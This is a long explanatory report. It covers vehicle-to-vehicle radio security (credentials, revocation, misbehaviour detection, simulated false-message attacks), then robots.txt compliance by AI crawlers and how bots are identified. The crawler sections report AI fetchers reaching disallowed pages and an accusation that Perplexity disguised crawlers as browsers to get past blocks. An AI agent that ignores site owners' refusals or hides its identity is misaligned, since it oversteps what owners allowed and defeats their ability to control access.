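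The FCC completed the switch from DSRC to C-V2X in November 2024 with technical rules for C-V2X. The FCC's *Wireless Telecommunications Bureau and Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Provide Guidance* (2025) sets 14 December 2026 as the last day for DSRC, after which roadside units that still use it lose their authorisation. This will affect few people, since the same notice calls two decades of DSRC deployment "extremely sparse" and counts 124 active licensees nationwide.

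Those who invested early must pay again to upgrade or replace their equipment. On a 28-mile stretch of Interstate 24 in Nashville, 125 of the 150 roadside units used DSRC, and USDOT's *Replacing DSRC Roadside Units With C-V2X Units* (2025) estimates that upgrading them costs about $1.8 million, or $14,400 each. Wyoming's pilot had an extra phase to replace its DSRC devices.

Federal grants are now the main driver of American deployment. The largest current programme, worth $60 million, pays for sites in Arizona, Texas and Utah. According to USDOT's *V2X Accelerator Reaches Critical Milestone*, the Texas and Utah sites held their readiness demonstrations in July and August 2026, and Arizona's was due later in the year. The sites must pass these tests to receive money for the next phase. Cars with factory-installed radios took part, an advance on the add-on boxes used in the earlier pilots.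 Even so, the new sites were still proving their readiness eleven years after the department picked its first three.

The design of the new projects suggests that planners have learned from the old ones. RCR Wireless' *DoT releases national V2X plan* describes a $19.6 million grant to connect 750 roadside units, some of them virtual, with about 400 buses, emergency vehicles and trucks around Phoenix. The services include green lights for ambulances and priority for buses and freight. Each needs only one equipped vehicle and one equipped junction, and the scheme has more junctions than vehicles, so even the first bus gets the full benefit.

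### Production cars in Europe

Volkswagen put radios in ordinary cars without a mandate, which NHTSA had doubted any manufacturer would do in large numbers. It has built about 2.3 million cars with Car2X, a system that lets nearby cars warn one another of hazards such as a breakdown or sudden braking. Car2X uses a European technology related to DSRC, so it would not work with the American system now being built.

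The owner has to switch the function on. A count of cars built is therefore only an upper limit on the number that transmit, and it is no measure of the crashes avoided. Even the upper limit is small. The European Union has roughly 250 million cars, so 2.3 million is a little under 1% of them. If those cars were spread evenly, about one encounter in 12,000 would be between two of them. If only half of the owners had switched the function on, it would be about one in 47,000. (The half is an invented figure.)

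Drivers in places where Volkswagens are popular will do better than this. Hazard warnings also work better than intersection warnings when few cars are equipped. A van at a crossroads has a few seconds to reach one particular driver, whereas a broken-down car can broadcast to every equipped car that passes until it is towed.

A car without a short-range radio can still report distant hazards over the mobile phone network, which *Saving Lives with Connectivity* recommends for road and traffic conditions over longer distances. Direct radio is for dangers that are seconds away, because it has less delay.

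### Sensors that report other road users

Cameras or radar can make up for some of the missing radios by reporting vehicles and people that send no messages. In New York, infrared cameras monitored the pedestrian crossings at ten junctions. When someone stepped into a crossing, the system sent a signal to the traffic signal controller, and approaching vehicles then received the information by radio and could warn their drivers. The pedestrian needed no device, so only the driver's car had to be equipped, as with other roadside messages.

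Talas and colleagues found that the system worked for crossings perpendicular to the traffic but seemed unreliable for parallel ones. Those are presumably the crossings that drivers cut across when turning, which is when they have the most to look out for. Newer sites have tried again. During the Texas demonstration in July 2026, rain was at times so heavy that drivers could barely see the traffic lights. According to the transport department, the system still detected pedestrians and other vulnerable road users and reported the state of the signals. This was one test at one junction, described by the agency that funds the programme, but drivers need the help in bad weather.

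Roadside sensors protect only the places where they are installed. Cars can do the same job as they move by broadcasting what their own sensors detect, and this helps even when few cars have radios. Suppose 10% of cars can share what they detect by radio, and five other cars have a clear view of a van that the driver cannot see. The chance that at least one of the five is equipped is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The driver's own car must also be equipped, so the driver gets a warning in about 4% of such cases, against 1% if the warning had to come from the van itself. If only 1% of cars are equipped, sharing makes a warning nearly five times as likely, but the driver still gets one in only about one case in 2,000.

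The calculation generously assumes that sensors are perfect, that the five cars are equipped independently of one another, and that all five are present. It fits city traffic better than a country road at night, where a speeding van and one other car may be the only vehicles for a kilometre. Shared sensors also cannot help where every participant's view is blocked, as at the merging lane that Wang and colleagues studied.

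The people the sensors detect get no warning themselves. A cyclist spotted by a roadside camera depends on the approaching driver having a working radio that uses the same standard as the junction's, and on that driver braking.

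## False messages from vehicles with valid certificates

A van that broadcasts the wrong position can set off a false warning or make a crossing look clear when the van is about to enter it, even though its messages have valid signatures.

### From enrolment to revocation

Carmakers developed the American Security Credential Management System (SCMS) with federal funding to keep forged messages out. *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (Brecht, Therriault and colleagues, 2018) describes its design. Several companies now issue certificates for real deployments, according to USDOT's *Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X) Security*.

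A car's radio joins the system once, in a secure place such as a factory, where it receives a list of authorities to trust and an enrolment certificate, which works like a passport. The car sends this certificate to a registration authority, never to other cars. The authority arranges a supply of short-lived certificates that contain no name, number plate or other real-world identifier. The car signs its messages with one of these and changes to another about every five minutes. This makes it hard for someone listening at two distant points on a road to tell whether the same car passed both.

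Ann Arbor's pilot used a new certificate for every five minutes of the year, or 105,120 per car. The average commute takes less than an hour a day, so more than 95% of those certificates would have gone unused, and Brecht and colleagues judged a three-year supply too expensive to store. In their design, each certificate is valid for a week and a car holds at least 20 for each week, which still requires about 300 billion certificates a year for 300 million vehicles.

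The system divides its records so that no single organisation can track a driver. The registration authority knows which car asked for certificates but cannot read them. A second body issues the certificates without knowing which car will get them and encrypts them so that only that car can read them.

If a message passes the signature, certificate and revocation checks but its content seems wrong, the receiving car can send it, with the sender's certificate, to a misbehaviour authority in an encrypted report. The authority compares reports from many cars. If it concludes that a vehicle is faulty or dishonest, it has the registration authority refuse that vehicle new certificates and adds the vehicle to the published revocation list. Other cars can use that single entry to recognise all of the vehicle's certificates from the week of revocation on, but not earlier ones, so revocation does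 not expose the driver's past journeys.

These measures block senders without a certificate, but they don't stop a certified vehicle from sending wrong data. Suppose a car in a country that drives on the right reports a position three metres to the left of its real one. It appears to be in the oncoming lane, so approaching drivers get warnings of a head-on crash. Brecht and colleagues give this as an example of deliberate misbehaviour, but a badly calibrated receiver in a car with a valid certificate could produce the same messages.

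The designers concluded in their risk assessment that the main danger of false messages was that drivers would tire of false warnings and switch the system off, lowering coverage for everyone else. NHTSA wanted to forbid an off switch, but drivers could still ignore warnings. The designers found no direct danger to life because they assumed that messages would only alert drivers and never control a car. That assumption fails for automated cars that brake in response to messages.

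### Is the message plausible?

Misbehaviour detection examines the contents of messages. The simplest check looks at one message alone. If a car receives a message from a radio with a range of 500 metres, and the message gives a position two kilometres away, something is wrong. Other checks compare a message with earlier ones from the same sender, with the receiving car's own sensor data, or with reports from neighbouring vehicles.

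Van der Heijden, Lukaseder and Kargl (2018) tested several such checks in *VeReMi*. One compares the speed stated in a message with the speed implied by the last two positions. The table applies this check to four invented cases, with messages one second apart and a tolerance of 5 metres per second, one of the settings tested in the paper.

| What the sender does | Distance between the two positions | Implied speed | Stated speed | Difference | Result |
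|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives steadily and reports correctly | 14 m | 14 m/s | 14 m/s | 0 | Accept |
| Reports a position that jumps | 60 m | 60 m/s | 14 m/s | 46 m/s | Reject |
| Brakes hard from 20 m/s and reports correctly | 16 m | 16 m/s | 12 m/s | 4 m/s | Accept |
| Shifts every position by the same 290 m | 14 m | 14 m/s | 14 m/s | 0 | Accept |

The third case shows why the tolerance cannot be very small. With a tolerance of 2.5 metres per second, the check would reject the honest car during an emergency stop, when other drivers most need its message. Sending ten messages a second shrinks the gap caused by braking to 0.4 metres per second, but it also makes position errors matter more. If two consecutive positions were each a metre out in opposite directions, the implied speed would be wrong by 20 metres per second.

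In the last case, the constant shift passes at any tolerance, since the false track moves just as the real car does.

A car's own radar could expose the shift by detecting the sender somewhere else. That works for a car directly ahead but not for the van behind the building, and drivers need the messages most where their cars' sensors cannot check them. Other connected cars may have a better view. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (Gaber, Wahid and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier system, MISO-V, that pooled neighbours' observations at a simulated T-junction to reject a vehicle that did not exist.

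A strict filter can also make driving less safe by discarding real emergency-braking messages, as Medam (2026) notes in *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles*. Medam proposes that the car's software take no more than 10 milliseconds to judge a message and pass doubtful ones to a roadside unit, which would compare observations from several vehicles. Medam reports no experiments on this design, which needs a roadside unit nearby.

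### Which lies get past the VeReMi checks

VeReMi is a public set of simulated message logs that lets researchers test detectors on the same data. It contains 225 runs, each covering 100 seconds of traffic in Luxembourg with between 35 and 519 vehicles. Each vehicle has a 10%, 20% or 30% chance of being an attacker, depending on the run. All attackers in a run send the same type of false position: a fixed point, the true position plus a constant shift, a random point on the map, a random point near the vehicle, or a position that stops changing while the vehicle drives on.

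The researchers measured precision, the share of flagged messages that were false, and recall, the share of false messages that a check flagged. With a generous limit, the radio-range check worked well against fixed and random points. It did much worse against false positions near the true one, because those usually lie within radio range. The speed check did surprisingly well against random points near the vehicle.

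The constant shift was among the hardest lies to catch. In dense traffic, a check that flags vehicles for moving too little had a precision of 0.3 against it at every setting. Attackers made up 30% of vehicles in those runs, so the check did no better than picking messages at random. The speed check did about as badly. The range check's success depended on where the receiver was, and a fourth check, which flags vehicles that appear suddenly at close range, never beat the others.

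A road map might expose the shift in VeReMi, which is about 290 metres and will often place a car inside a building. A map would help less against the three-metre shift in Brecht and colleagues' example, which only moves a car into the next lane. All four VeReMi checks would probably accept that message too.

Newer detectors learn to recognise false messages. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data*, Sedar and Kalalas (2026) trained one on VeReMi and tested it with up to 20% of the data missing, as happens when buildings block signals or sensors fail. With 20% of values missing at random, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect detector, was 0.88 for fixed false positions and 0.86 for random ones. It consistently beat a standard machine-learning method across the patterns of missing data tested, but was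 highly vulnerable to attackers who exploited natural gaps in the data. Treating gaps as suspicious could counter such attacks, though it would also penalise honest cars driving behind buildings.

### Asking the neighbours

A hazard report is harder to check than a position, because only vehicles near the hazard can tell whether it exists. Trust management lets those vehicles rate one another. *IPEK* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut, 2026) simulated 150 vehicles on a two-kilometre square of city streets with 40 hazards that appeared and disappeared. The most strategic attackers reported minor hazards correctly to build a good reputation, then denied serious ones. In the harder tests, the attackers also gave one another the best possible ratings and honest vehicles the worst.

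A vehicle that reaches a hazard compares the reports it has received with what it detects itself, and sends its ratings of them to a central authority. Vehicles lose trust faster than they gain it. One lie about a critical hazard lowers a vehicle's trust score from 0.8 to 0.265, and the vehicle then needs 43 correct reports on trivial hazards to regain its earlier score. The authority also gives less weight to vehicles whose ratings regularly differ from the median. It revokes a vehicle whose overall score stays below a threshold for three 50-second rounds.

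When about a quarter of vehicles lied about serious hazards and colluded on ratings, the system revoked 89.5% of the attackers and 7.8% of the honest vehicles. Among 150 vehicles, that is roughly 34 of 38 attackers and 9 of 112 honest vehicles. Revoking an attacker took 251 seconds on average. With the same share of attackers, those who alternated between lying and honesty every 20 seconds were the hardest to catch. The system took 445 seconds on average to revoke them, and it wrongly revoked 15.5% of honest vehicles.

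The next table combines all the tests in which attackers colluded on ratings. It compares IPEK with beta reputation, a standard method that adds up good and bad ratings.

| Attackers' share of vehicles | Honest vehicles revoked, IPEK | Honest vehicles revoked, beta reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20% | 3% | 15% |
| 21–28% | 12% | 33% |
| 29–32% | 19% | 36% |
| 33–36% | 53% | 51% |
| 37–40% | 73% | 66% |
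| 41–44% | 94% | 74% |

IPEK fails once attackers make up more than about a third of the vehicles, because they are then often the majority of witnesses at a hazard. Their ratings determine the median, so the authority starts to distrust the honest minority, and IPEK revokes honest vehicles while keeping the attackers. IPEK still worked with 40% attackers when they lied only about hazards and rated other vehicles honestly.

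Colluding drivers need a majority only at a particular hazard, which is easier to imagine than a conspiracy of a third of all drivers. The rating check needs at least three witnesses per vehicle, so two colluding cars can form a majority. When few cars have radios, most hazards will have fewer than three connected witnesses, and the check cannot run. Low coverage therefore weakens both the warnings and the defence against false messages.

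### Privacy against accountability

IPEK assumes that every vehicle keeps one identity for the whole simulation, but the SCMS tries to prevent vehicles from doing so. IPEK needs 251 seconds to catch an attacker, and a car that changes certificates every five minutes may have a new one soon afterward. Other cars then cannot tell that it sent the earlier false report, so any reputation they gave it no longer applies.

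To connect the two reports, the misbehaviour authority asks the body that issued the certificates for some encrypted data, then asks one of two "linkage authorities" whether the data belong to the same vehicle. The linkage authority can answer with just yes or no. To revoke the vehicle, the misbehaviour authority needs the cooperation of the certificate issuer, the registration authority and both linkage authorities. Brecht and colleagues also recommend limiting the number of requests and auditing the logs regularly. These rules make it hard for an employee to follow a particular driver's movements, but they also slow the response to a vehicle that keeps sending false data.

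Holding 20 valid certificates at once creates another problem: one car can pose as several. *SECMACE* (2017), a design for a rival credential system, warns that a single vehicle could send hazard reports that seem to come from many. This would undermine any method that counts witnesses. In a simulation of 150 vehicles like IPEK's, four cars that each used 20 identities would account for 80 of 226 apparent vehicles, or 35%, which is past the point where IPEK broke down. (This is a rough calculation, and Abasıkeleş-Turgut left such attacks out of the study.)

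The usual remedy, as *SECMACE* explains, is to give a vehicle certificates whose lifetimes do not overlap and secure hardware that signs with only one at a time. A car that changes certificates every five minutes would then need 2,016 a week. Using each one for longer would reduce that number but make the car easier to track. According to *Towards a Zero Trust Decentralized Identity Management System for Secure Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), frequent changes strain storage and distribution, while rare changes let observers link a vehicle's messages.

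Revocation is also limited by how much each car can store. The design assumes that every car can hold at least 10,000 entries, about 400 kilobytes. If 1% of 300 million vehicles needed revoking, the list would have three million entries and take up about 120 megabytes. Cars with little storage would keep only the most relevant entries, such as those for nearby vehicles or the worst offenders. Ordinary faults could fill the list faster than deliberate attacks.

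The list also has to reach cars that seldom connect to the internet. Brecht and colleagues suggest that cars pass it to one another as they meet, and cite a simulation in which a single roadside radio spread a list across the Zurich area within a few hours. This method also depends on coverage. A vehicle revoked by mistake cannot simply be removed from the list. Its radio must be wiped and enrolled again in a secure place. The nine honest drivers in the IPEK example would each have to go through this.

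### What false messages do to traffic

A detector's score does not measure how much harm the false messages it misses would cause. In November 2026, Gaber and colleagues published simulations in which vehicles acted on the messages they received. Each run covered an hour of traffic with 1,870 vehicles, including 374 attackers. A further 150 vehicles adjusted their speed in response to messages, using software that followed the car ahead, reacted to emergency braking and avoided collisions at junctions. The researchers ran the simulation once with honest messages, once for each of nine groups of attacks, and once with all nine groups combined.

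Collisions rose from 66 in the honest run to 105 when attackers sent false reports of speed and forward motion. In the other nine attack runs, the totals ranged from 60 to 76. With only one run of each kind, differences that small could easily be chance, but 105 stands out. In 17 of the 105 collisions, at least one vehicle was acting on a false message at the time. The other 88 may have been knock-on effects or chance. Attackers who flooded the radio channel sent twice as many messages as in most other attacks, but there were no more collisions than usual.

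In one case, a stationary vehicle reported a speed of 46 metres per second (166 km/h), and the car behind accelerated and hit it at about 24 km/h. The speed check in VeReMi would have rejected that message at any setting because the sender's position was not changing. The false messages that cause the most crashes may therefore not be the hardest to detect. Gaber and colleagues did not include a detector, so their results cover only unfiltered messages.

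False messages can also affect vehicles that never receive them. In the mixed run, a stationary attacker reported that it was accelerating, so car A began to move. Car A then broadcast its real movement, and car B accelerated in response. Car A's message was accurate, so even a perfect detector in car B would have accepted it. Earlier datasets such as VeReMi cannot show this effect because their recorded traffic does not react to the messages.

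These simulations don't give a reliable estimate of the size of the harm. Sixty-six collisions an hour among 1,870 vehicles is far more than real traffic would produce even without attackers. The simulator normally stops cars from driving dangerously close to the one ahead, but the researchers turned that check off for vehicles following message-based commands. They also tested only one town's traffic. A real automated car would probably keep its radar or camera on and notice a stationary vehicle ahead.

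### How much has been tested on real roads

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulation. *Performance Evaluation of V2X Communication Using Large-Scale Traffic Data* (2026) notes that only a small number of production vehicles send regular messages about their position and movement, which leaves researchers few real messages to study. It used recorded movements of more than 100,000 vehicles but had to simulate the radio messages between them.

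The whole process has been tested on real radios at least once. In January 2020, INTEGRITY Security Services (2020), a company that sells credential services, announced that vehicle and roadside units at a federal research centre had detected staged misbehaviour, reported it and received a revocation list that removed the offending device. The announcement, *Register for "A Deep Dive into Secure Product Development Frameworks (SPDF)" Webinar*, is the vendor's own account.

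ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Security; Misbehaviour Reporting service; Release 2* (2023), a European standard, specifies how vehicles report suspicious messages to a central authority. ETSI issued a new version in January 2026. North America still lacks a common certificate policy, according to *Credential Management Supporting V2X Commercial Deployments*, a paper from 5GAA, an association of car and telecoms companies. Without one, cars that rely on different certificate providers may have no agreed basis for trusting each other's honest messages.

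None of the detection studies above uses false messages from a deployed fleet, so their results don't show how often real vehicles send them. The false blind-spot alerts and poor satellite positioning in New York's pilot suggest that equipment will produce some even when no one is trying to deceive.

The simulations contain far more attackers than a real road probably would, and the rarer attackers are, the larger the share of flagged vehicles that are honest. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the vehicles that send false data and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones, which is about the best rate IPEK achieved. If 10% of 100,000 vehicles sent false data, the lowest share in VeReMi, the detector would flag 9,000 correctly and 900 by mistake. If only 100 of them did, it would flag 90 correctly and 999 by mistake. About eleven in twelve flagged vehicles would then be honest, and revoking them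 all would mostly remove working radios from a system that already has too few.

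## robots.txt, a request that crawlers may decline

The web's oldest system for managing crawlers is a text file called robots.txt. It has no certificates, misbehaviour reports or revocation, so a crawler that disregards a website owner's wishes faces no penalty comparable to the one for vehicles, which can lose their certificates if they keep sending false data.

### What a site writes in the file

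A crawler is a program that follows links from page to page and downloads what it finds. The use of robots.txt to guide crawlers began in 1994, as Calvano (2025), in *AI Bots and Robots.txt*, recounts, and the IETF made it a formal standard in 2022. The owner puts the file at a fixed address at the top of the site, so that every crawler knows where to look. An invented recipe site might publish this one:

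```
User-agent: Googlebot
Allow: /

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
Crawl-delay: 30
```

A site owner might use robots.txt to let Google's search crawler fetch everything and to ask GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, to fetch nothing. The same file might ask all other crawlers, covered by an asterisk, to keep out of the drafts folder and wait 30 seconds between pages. A cooperative crawler downloads the file before anything else, finds the lines that apply to its name and follows them.

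Nothing enforces these lines, so the server will send a disallowed page to any program that requests it unless the owner has set up a separate block. The owner must also know the name of each crawler to exclude, and new ones keep appearing. Banning all crawlers would keep search engines out too.

Some names in robots.txt files don't belong to any crawler. For example, a site owner can disallow "Google-Extended" to ask Google not to train AI models on the site's pages. Googlebot still fetches those pages for search, so the owner can't tell from the site's logs whether Google complies.

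### Why search engines complied

For most of the file's history, website owners and search engines both gained from cooperating. According to Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for websites, owners let search crawlers in because search results brought them visitors, and visitors brought advertising revenue. A search engine that ignored the file would have gained a few unwanted pages and annoyed the owners whose work it depended on.

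AI companies run crawlers for three purposes. Training crawlers such as GPTBot collect text and pictures for building models. Search crawlers such as OAI-SearchBot index pages so a chatbot can find them later. Fetchers such as ChatGPT-User load a page when a user's question calls for it. All three can contribute to answers that leave readers little reason to visit the site. PPC Land's *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* (2026) reports Cloudflare figures that range, depending on the operator, from 118 pages crawled for every visitor sent back to nearly 50,000.

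AI bot traffic has also grown. TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn* reports that TollBit counted one AI visit for every 200 human visits at the start of 2025 and one for every 31 at the end. TollBit sells bot monitoring and a paywall for bots, and Cloudflare sells bot blocking, so both gain when site owners believe that crawlers ignore robots.txt. Their definitions therefore need careful checking.

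### A controlled test at one university

*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025) is a study by researchers with no product to sell. It covers 130 self-declared bots that visited 36 websites at Duke University over 40 days in early 2025. On one busy site, staff also changed the robots.txt file every two weeks. They restricted almost nothing at first, then asked bots to wait 30 seconds between pages, then to stay inside a single folder, and finally to stay out altogether. The last two rules exempted eight bots, mostly from search engines.

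The table shows the share of behaviour that complied with each rule, for six of the nine categories of bot.

| Type of bot | Wait 30 seconds | Stay in one folder | Stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistants (fetchers) | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| AI training crawlers | 56% | 35% | 77% |
| AI search crawlers | 90% | 67% | 35% |
| Search-marketing crawlers | 65% | 83% | 64% |
| Search engine crawlers | 78% | 37% | 19% |
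| Browsers run by scripts | 4% | 28% | 1% |
| Average of all bots | 62% | 31% | 26% |

Kim and colleagues concluded that bots obey strict rules less than lenient ones. The averages support that, but part of the drop in compliance comes from how they measured it. Many bots already left 30 seconds between pages before anyone asked them to, and a bot that requested only one page counted as obedient. The averages also give more weight to bots that make more requests, so a bot that stops crawling to obey a total ban counts for less than one that continues.

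The AI companies' bots partly contradict the trend. GPTBot scored 31% on the single folder and 100% on the total ban, and ClaudeBot, Anthropic's training crawler, scored 100% on both. Bytespider, from TikTok's owner ByteDance, scored 0% and 3%. The AI assistants category is in effect one bot, ChatGPT-User, whose scores match the category's exactly.

Applebot lowered the compliance rate of the AI search crawlers, with only 4% compliance under the total ban. This may reflect a different reading of the file rather than defiance. Apple's guidance for site owners says that Applebot follows the rules for Googlebot when a file names Googlebot but not Applebot, and the Duke file let Googlebot in.

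Many bots never read robots.txt. In each of the two stricter tests, 15 of 47 bots never downloaded the file, so at most 68% could have been following it. On other Duke sites, fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers checked the file again within a week, although Google's convention is to check daily. A new rule can therefore take more than a week to reach a bot. Impostors using well-known names probably account for some of the violations, but few requests looked suspicious, for example only 33 of the 9,103 made under Googlebot's name.

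### The owners who never write a rule

The file also depends on site owners taking part. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo et al., 2025) surveyed 203 professional artists and found that 59% had never heard of robots.txt. After learning what it does, many wanted to use it against AI crawlers, though most did not trust AI companies to respect it. Many also lacked the technical means to change the file. Owners of popular sites were better placed, and more than 10% of those sites banned AI crawlers by name after the companies announced the names. A few later lifted their bans, probably because they had signed licensing deals.

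Liu and colleagues then put robots.txt files on their own sites to see which AI crawlers complied. They could judge only eight of the 24 names on their list, because the other 16 either belonged to crawlers that never visited or, like Google-Extended, are not used by any crawler. Seven of the eight complied, including GPTBot, ClaudeBot, ChatGPT-User and Applebot, but Bytespider did not. Some lesser-known AI apps also ignored the file.

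Whether it is enough for seven out of eight crawlers to comply depends on what the site owner wants. If the problem is an overloaded server, robots.txt solves most of it. An artist who wants her pictures kept out of every training set needs all the crawlers to comply, since a single crawler's copy could end up in one. She also has to exclude collectors such as Common Crawl, because some AI companies use their archives instead of crawling the web themselves.

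### Pages fetched because somebody asked

TollBit's figures suggest that compliance has worsened. Its *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reports that 13.26% of requests from AI bots went against robots.txt in the second quarter of that year, four times the earlier share. Its report on the first half of 2026 found that about 15% of identified AI page fetchers reached disallowed pages on European sites, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot* (2026). These two percentages do not show a trend, because the first is a share of requests from all AI bots and the second covers only fetchers.

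Search Engine Journal reports that ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and YouBot did most of the fetching of disallowed pages. Almost half of the European sites whose robots.txt files named one of these bots still had it fetch disallowed pages. ChatGPT-User did so on the most sites, and it is also the fetcher that the most sites disallow. Only 9% of European sites disallow Anthropic's Claude-User, against 26% in North America. PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026) points out that a bot cannot break a rule if no site has named it, so a low count may only mean that the bot is obscure.

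A year earlier ChatGPT-User had obeyed a total ban at Duke and passed the test by Liu and colleagues. In December 2025 OpenAI removed its documentation's statement that this fetcher follows robots.txt. The documentation now says that the rules may not apply because a user started the request. This policy change probably explains much of the difference, though one university site and a sample of commercial customers are not directly comparable.

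Perplexity, an AI search company, says its fetcher generally ignores the file for the same reason OpenAI gives, and Google took the same position for its Google-Agent in March 2026. Anthropic says all three of its bots respect the file, including the one that acts for users.

The case for OpenAI's position starts with a comparison to browsers. When somebody types an address, the browser loads the page without checking robots.txt, and nobody objects. An assistant that loads the same page for the same person looks more like a browser than a crawler working through a whole site on its own schedule.

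Site owners answer that a person with a browser sees the page, with its advertisements and invitation to subscribe, whereas a chatbot's user may see only two sentences of it. Owners also can't check that a person asked for the page. Liu and colleagues add that if a company trains on its users' conversations, the fetched text could end up in its training data.

The argument about browsers is strongest against a general ban, which an owner may have written with crawlers in mind. It is much weaker where the file names ChatGPT-User, as it did on the sites in TollBit's count. That line can only refer to pages fetched for users, so the owner has considered the case and refused. The remaining dispute is whether an owner is entitled to refuse a reader's choice of software, which robots.txt cannot settle.

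Banning crawlers can also do a site more harm than good. OpenAI says that a site that disallows OAI-SearchBot will not appear in ChatGPT's search answers. An owner who bans every OpenAI bot therefore loses that visibility, and the fetcher may still ignore the ban.

In August 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity of using undeclared crawlers that looked like an ordinary browser to reach sites that had refused its declared ones. Cloudflare cited customer complaints and its own tests on new sites it had set up to bar all bots, and it removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had mistaken an outside browser service's traffic for Perplexity's. It also said that its assistant fetched pages to answer users' questions and did not train models on them.

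The two companies disagreed about whose requests these were, and outsiders could not easily check. Even if Perplexity was right about what its users are entitled to, that does not justify hiding who is making the requests. A site owner can block a fetcher that ignores robots.txt only if the fetcher identifies itself.

### Blocking at the network

Site owners who no longer trust robots.txt can use a proxy service to refuse crawlers' requests before they reach the site. One service can do this for thousands of sites at once, and Cloudflare's covers more than 20% of web domains. In December 2024, Cloudflare released a tool that turns the lines of a robots.txt file into firewall rules.

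Blocking has become more common. SEOmator's *Monthly AI Crawler Report* (2026), which uses Cloudflare's public data, found that servers answered 13.0% of AI bots' requests with "forbidden" in November 2026, up from 5.9% in January but down from a peak of 17.3% in October. The share of sampled robots.txt files that disallow GPTBot also rose, from 12.8% in early October to 21.5% at the end of November. Some of that rise may come from a Cloudflare feature, introduced in August, that writes such lines for its customers.

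Liu and colleagues found that blocking protects sites better than robots.txt does, but only partly. The blockers they tested used incomplete lists of AI crawlers and could not stop training by Google, Meta or the data company Webz.io. Google is the hardest case, because Googlebot gathers pages for both search and training, and few site owners can do without appearing in Google's search results. Lee and Becker called this a Faustian bargain in *Your site, your rules*, a Cloudflare announcement of July 2026.

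They responded with new default settings, to start on 15 September. New sites would block training crawlers and user-driven agents on pages with advertisements. A crawler with several purposes would face the strictest rule that applied to any of those purposes, so an owner who blocked training would also block Googlebot, Applebot and Microsoft's Bingbot.

Several reports still describe that plan as the one that took effect, but Cloudflare softened it twice before the date arrived. In August, *Say it once* (Lee, 2026) announced that new sites funded by advertising would start with training set to "Disallow" and other new sites with no restrictions. Lee did not mention agents on the advertising-funded sites, so it is unclear whether the July default for agents survived.

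Then, on 15 September, Cloudflare gave site owners a way to refuse AI training without blocking Googlebot, as Rijo (2026) describes in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*. The "Disallow AI Training" setting writes the refusal into robots.txt and blocks the crawlers that Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI use only for training. Google's, Apple's and Microsoft's crawlers can still crawl for search. Owners who want to block those crawlers too can choose "Block", but they lose their search listing. Cloudflare moved the sites that had been blocking training, about 17% of its total, to "Disallow AI Training".

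To keep their access, the three companies must meet the conditions Lee listed: honour a no-training request, let owners opt out of AI summaries, show which pages they made available for training, and show publicly that refusing training does not harm a site's ordinary search results. Google and Apple already honour training opt-outs (Southern, 2026, *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot*), and Bing's support for the new robots.txt rule is due in early 2027. So owners must again rely on a request when dealing with the companies that can send them the most search traffic, though more reporting and the threat of a block now back it up.

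Researchers at Rutgers and Wharton found that news publishers that blocked AI crawlers through robots.txt lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks, PPC Land reports.

Some site owners would rather be paid. In July 2025 Cloudflare began a private trial of "pay per crawl", in which a publisher sets a price and the server answers an AI crawler with a demand for payment. A year later it replaced per-page charges with payments to publishers when their work contributes to an AI answer. TollBit says that hits on its paywall for bots rose by about 360% between the first and second quarters of 2025. A hit means that a bot reached the paywall, whether or not it paid.

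### Opt-outs with legal force

European Union law gives some of these requests legal weight. The copyright directive of 2019 allows companies to mine text and data from works they can lawfully access, unless the rights holder has reserved that right. For work published online, the reservation should be machine-readable. The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models to have a policy for finding and respecting such reservations.

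Neither law lists the signals that count. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, commits its signatories to follow robots.txt and respect other suitable signals. The European Commission held a consultation from December 2025 to January 2026 to decide which other signals are suitable, with the aim of publishing an agreed list.

A list would make it harder for a company to claim that it did not recognise a refusal. It would help less where the rights holder does not control the website. A photographer whose picture appears in a newspaper cannot edit the newspaper's robots.txt, so they need a signal attached to the picture itself. The list may also not cover fetching pages for users, because the AI Act's duty concerns companies that build models, and a chatbot that loads one page to answer one question is not obviously mining it.

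Britain's Competition and Markets Authority instead ordered one company, Google, in June 2026 to give publishers more control over AI use of their work. Google began testing a switch that removes a whole site from its AI summaries, and a version for single pages is due in March 2027. The main obligations were set to take legal force on 3 December 2026.

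## Signed web requests as proof of which agent is calling

A robots.txt file sets rules for crawlers by name, and many of the firewalls that enforce those rules also rely on the name. Both depend on crawlers giving their real names. Websites have long had three ways to check, but none of them identifies the company that runs the bot.

### The old ways of recognising a bot

The user-agent string is the weakest check, because any program can send any name. It also works poorly for honest operators. Many agents load pages in a browser such as Chrome and send Chrome's name so that the pages display properly, which leaves them no good way to give their own. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) lists the names that a set of test websites received. They include DuckAssistBot and two Meta crawlers, but also ordinary Chrome and Edge strings that don't mention a bot.

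The second check uses the IP address that a request comes from. Some operators publish the ranges of addresses their bots use, and an outsider cannot easily send requests from those addresses. But many agents run on machines rented from a cloud company, which owns the addresses and publishes them as its own. If the agent's operator also publishes them, a site has little evidence that they belong to the operator's machines. Addresses also change hands, so a site with an old list may block the real bot at its new address and admit whoever now uses the old one. An operator can buy its own block of addresses, but Meunier and Major describe this as expensive and slow, and the block may come with a previous user's bad reputation.

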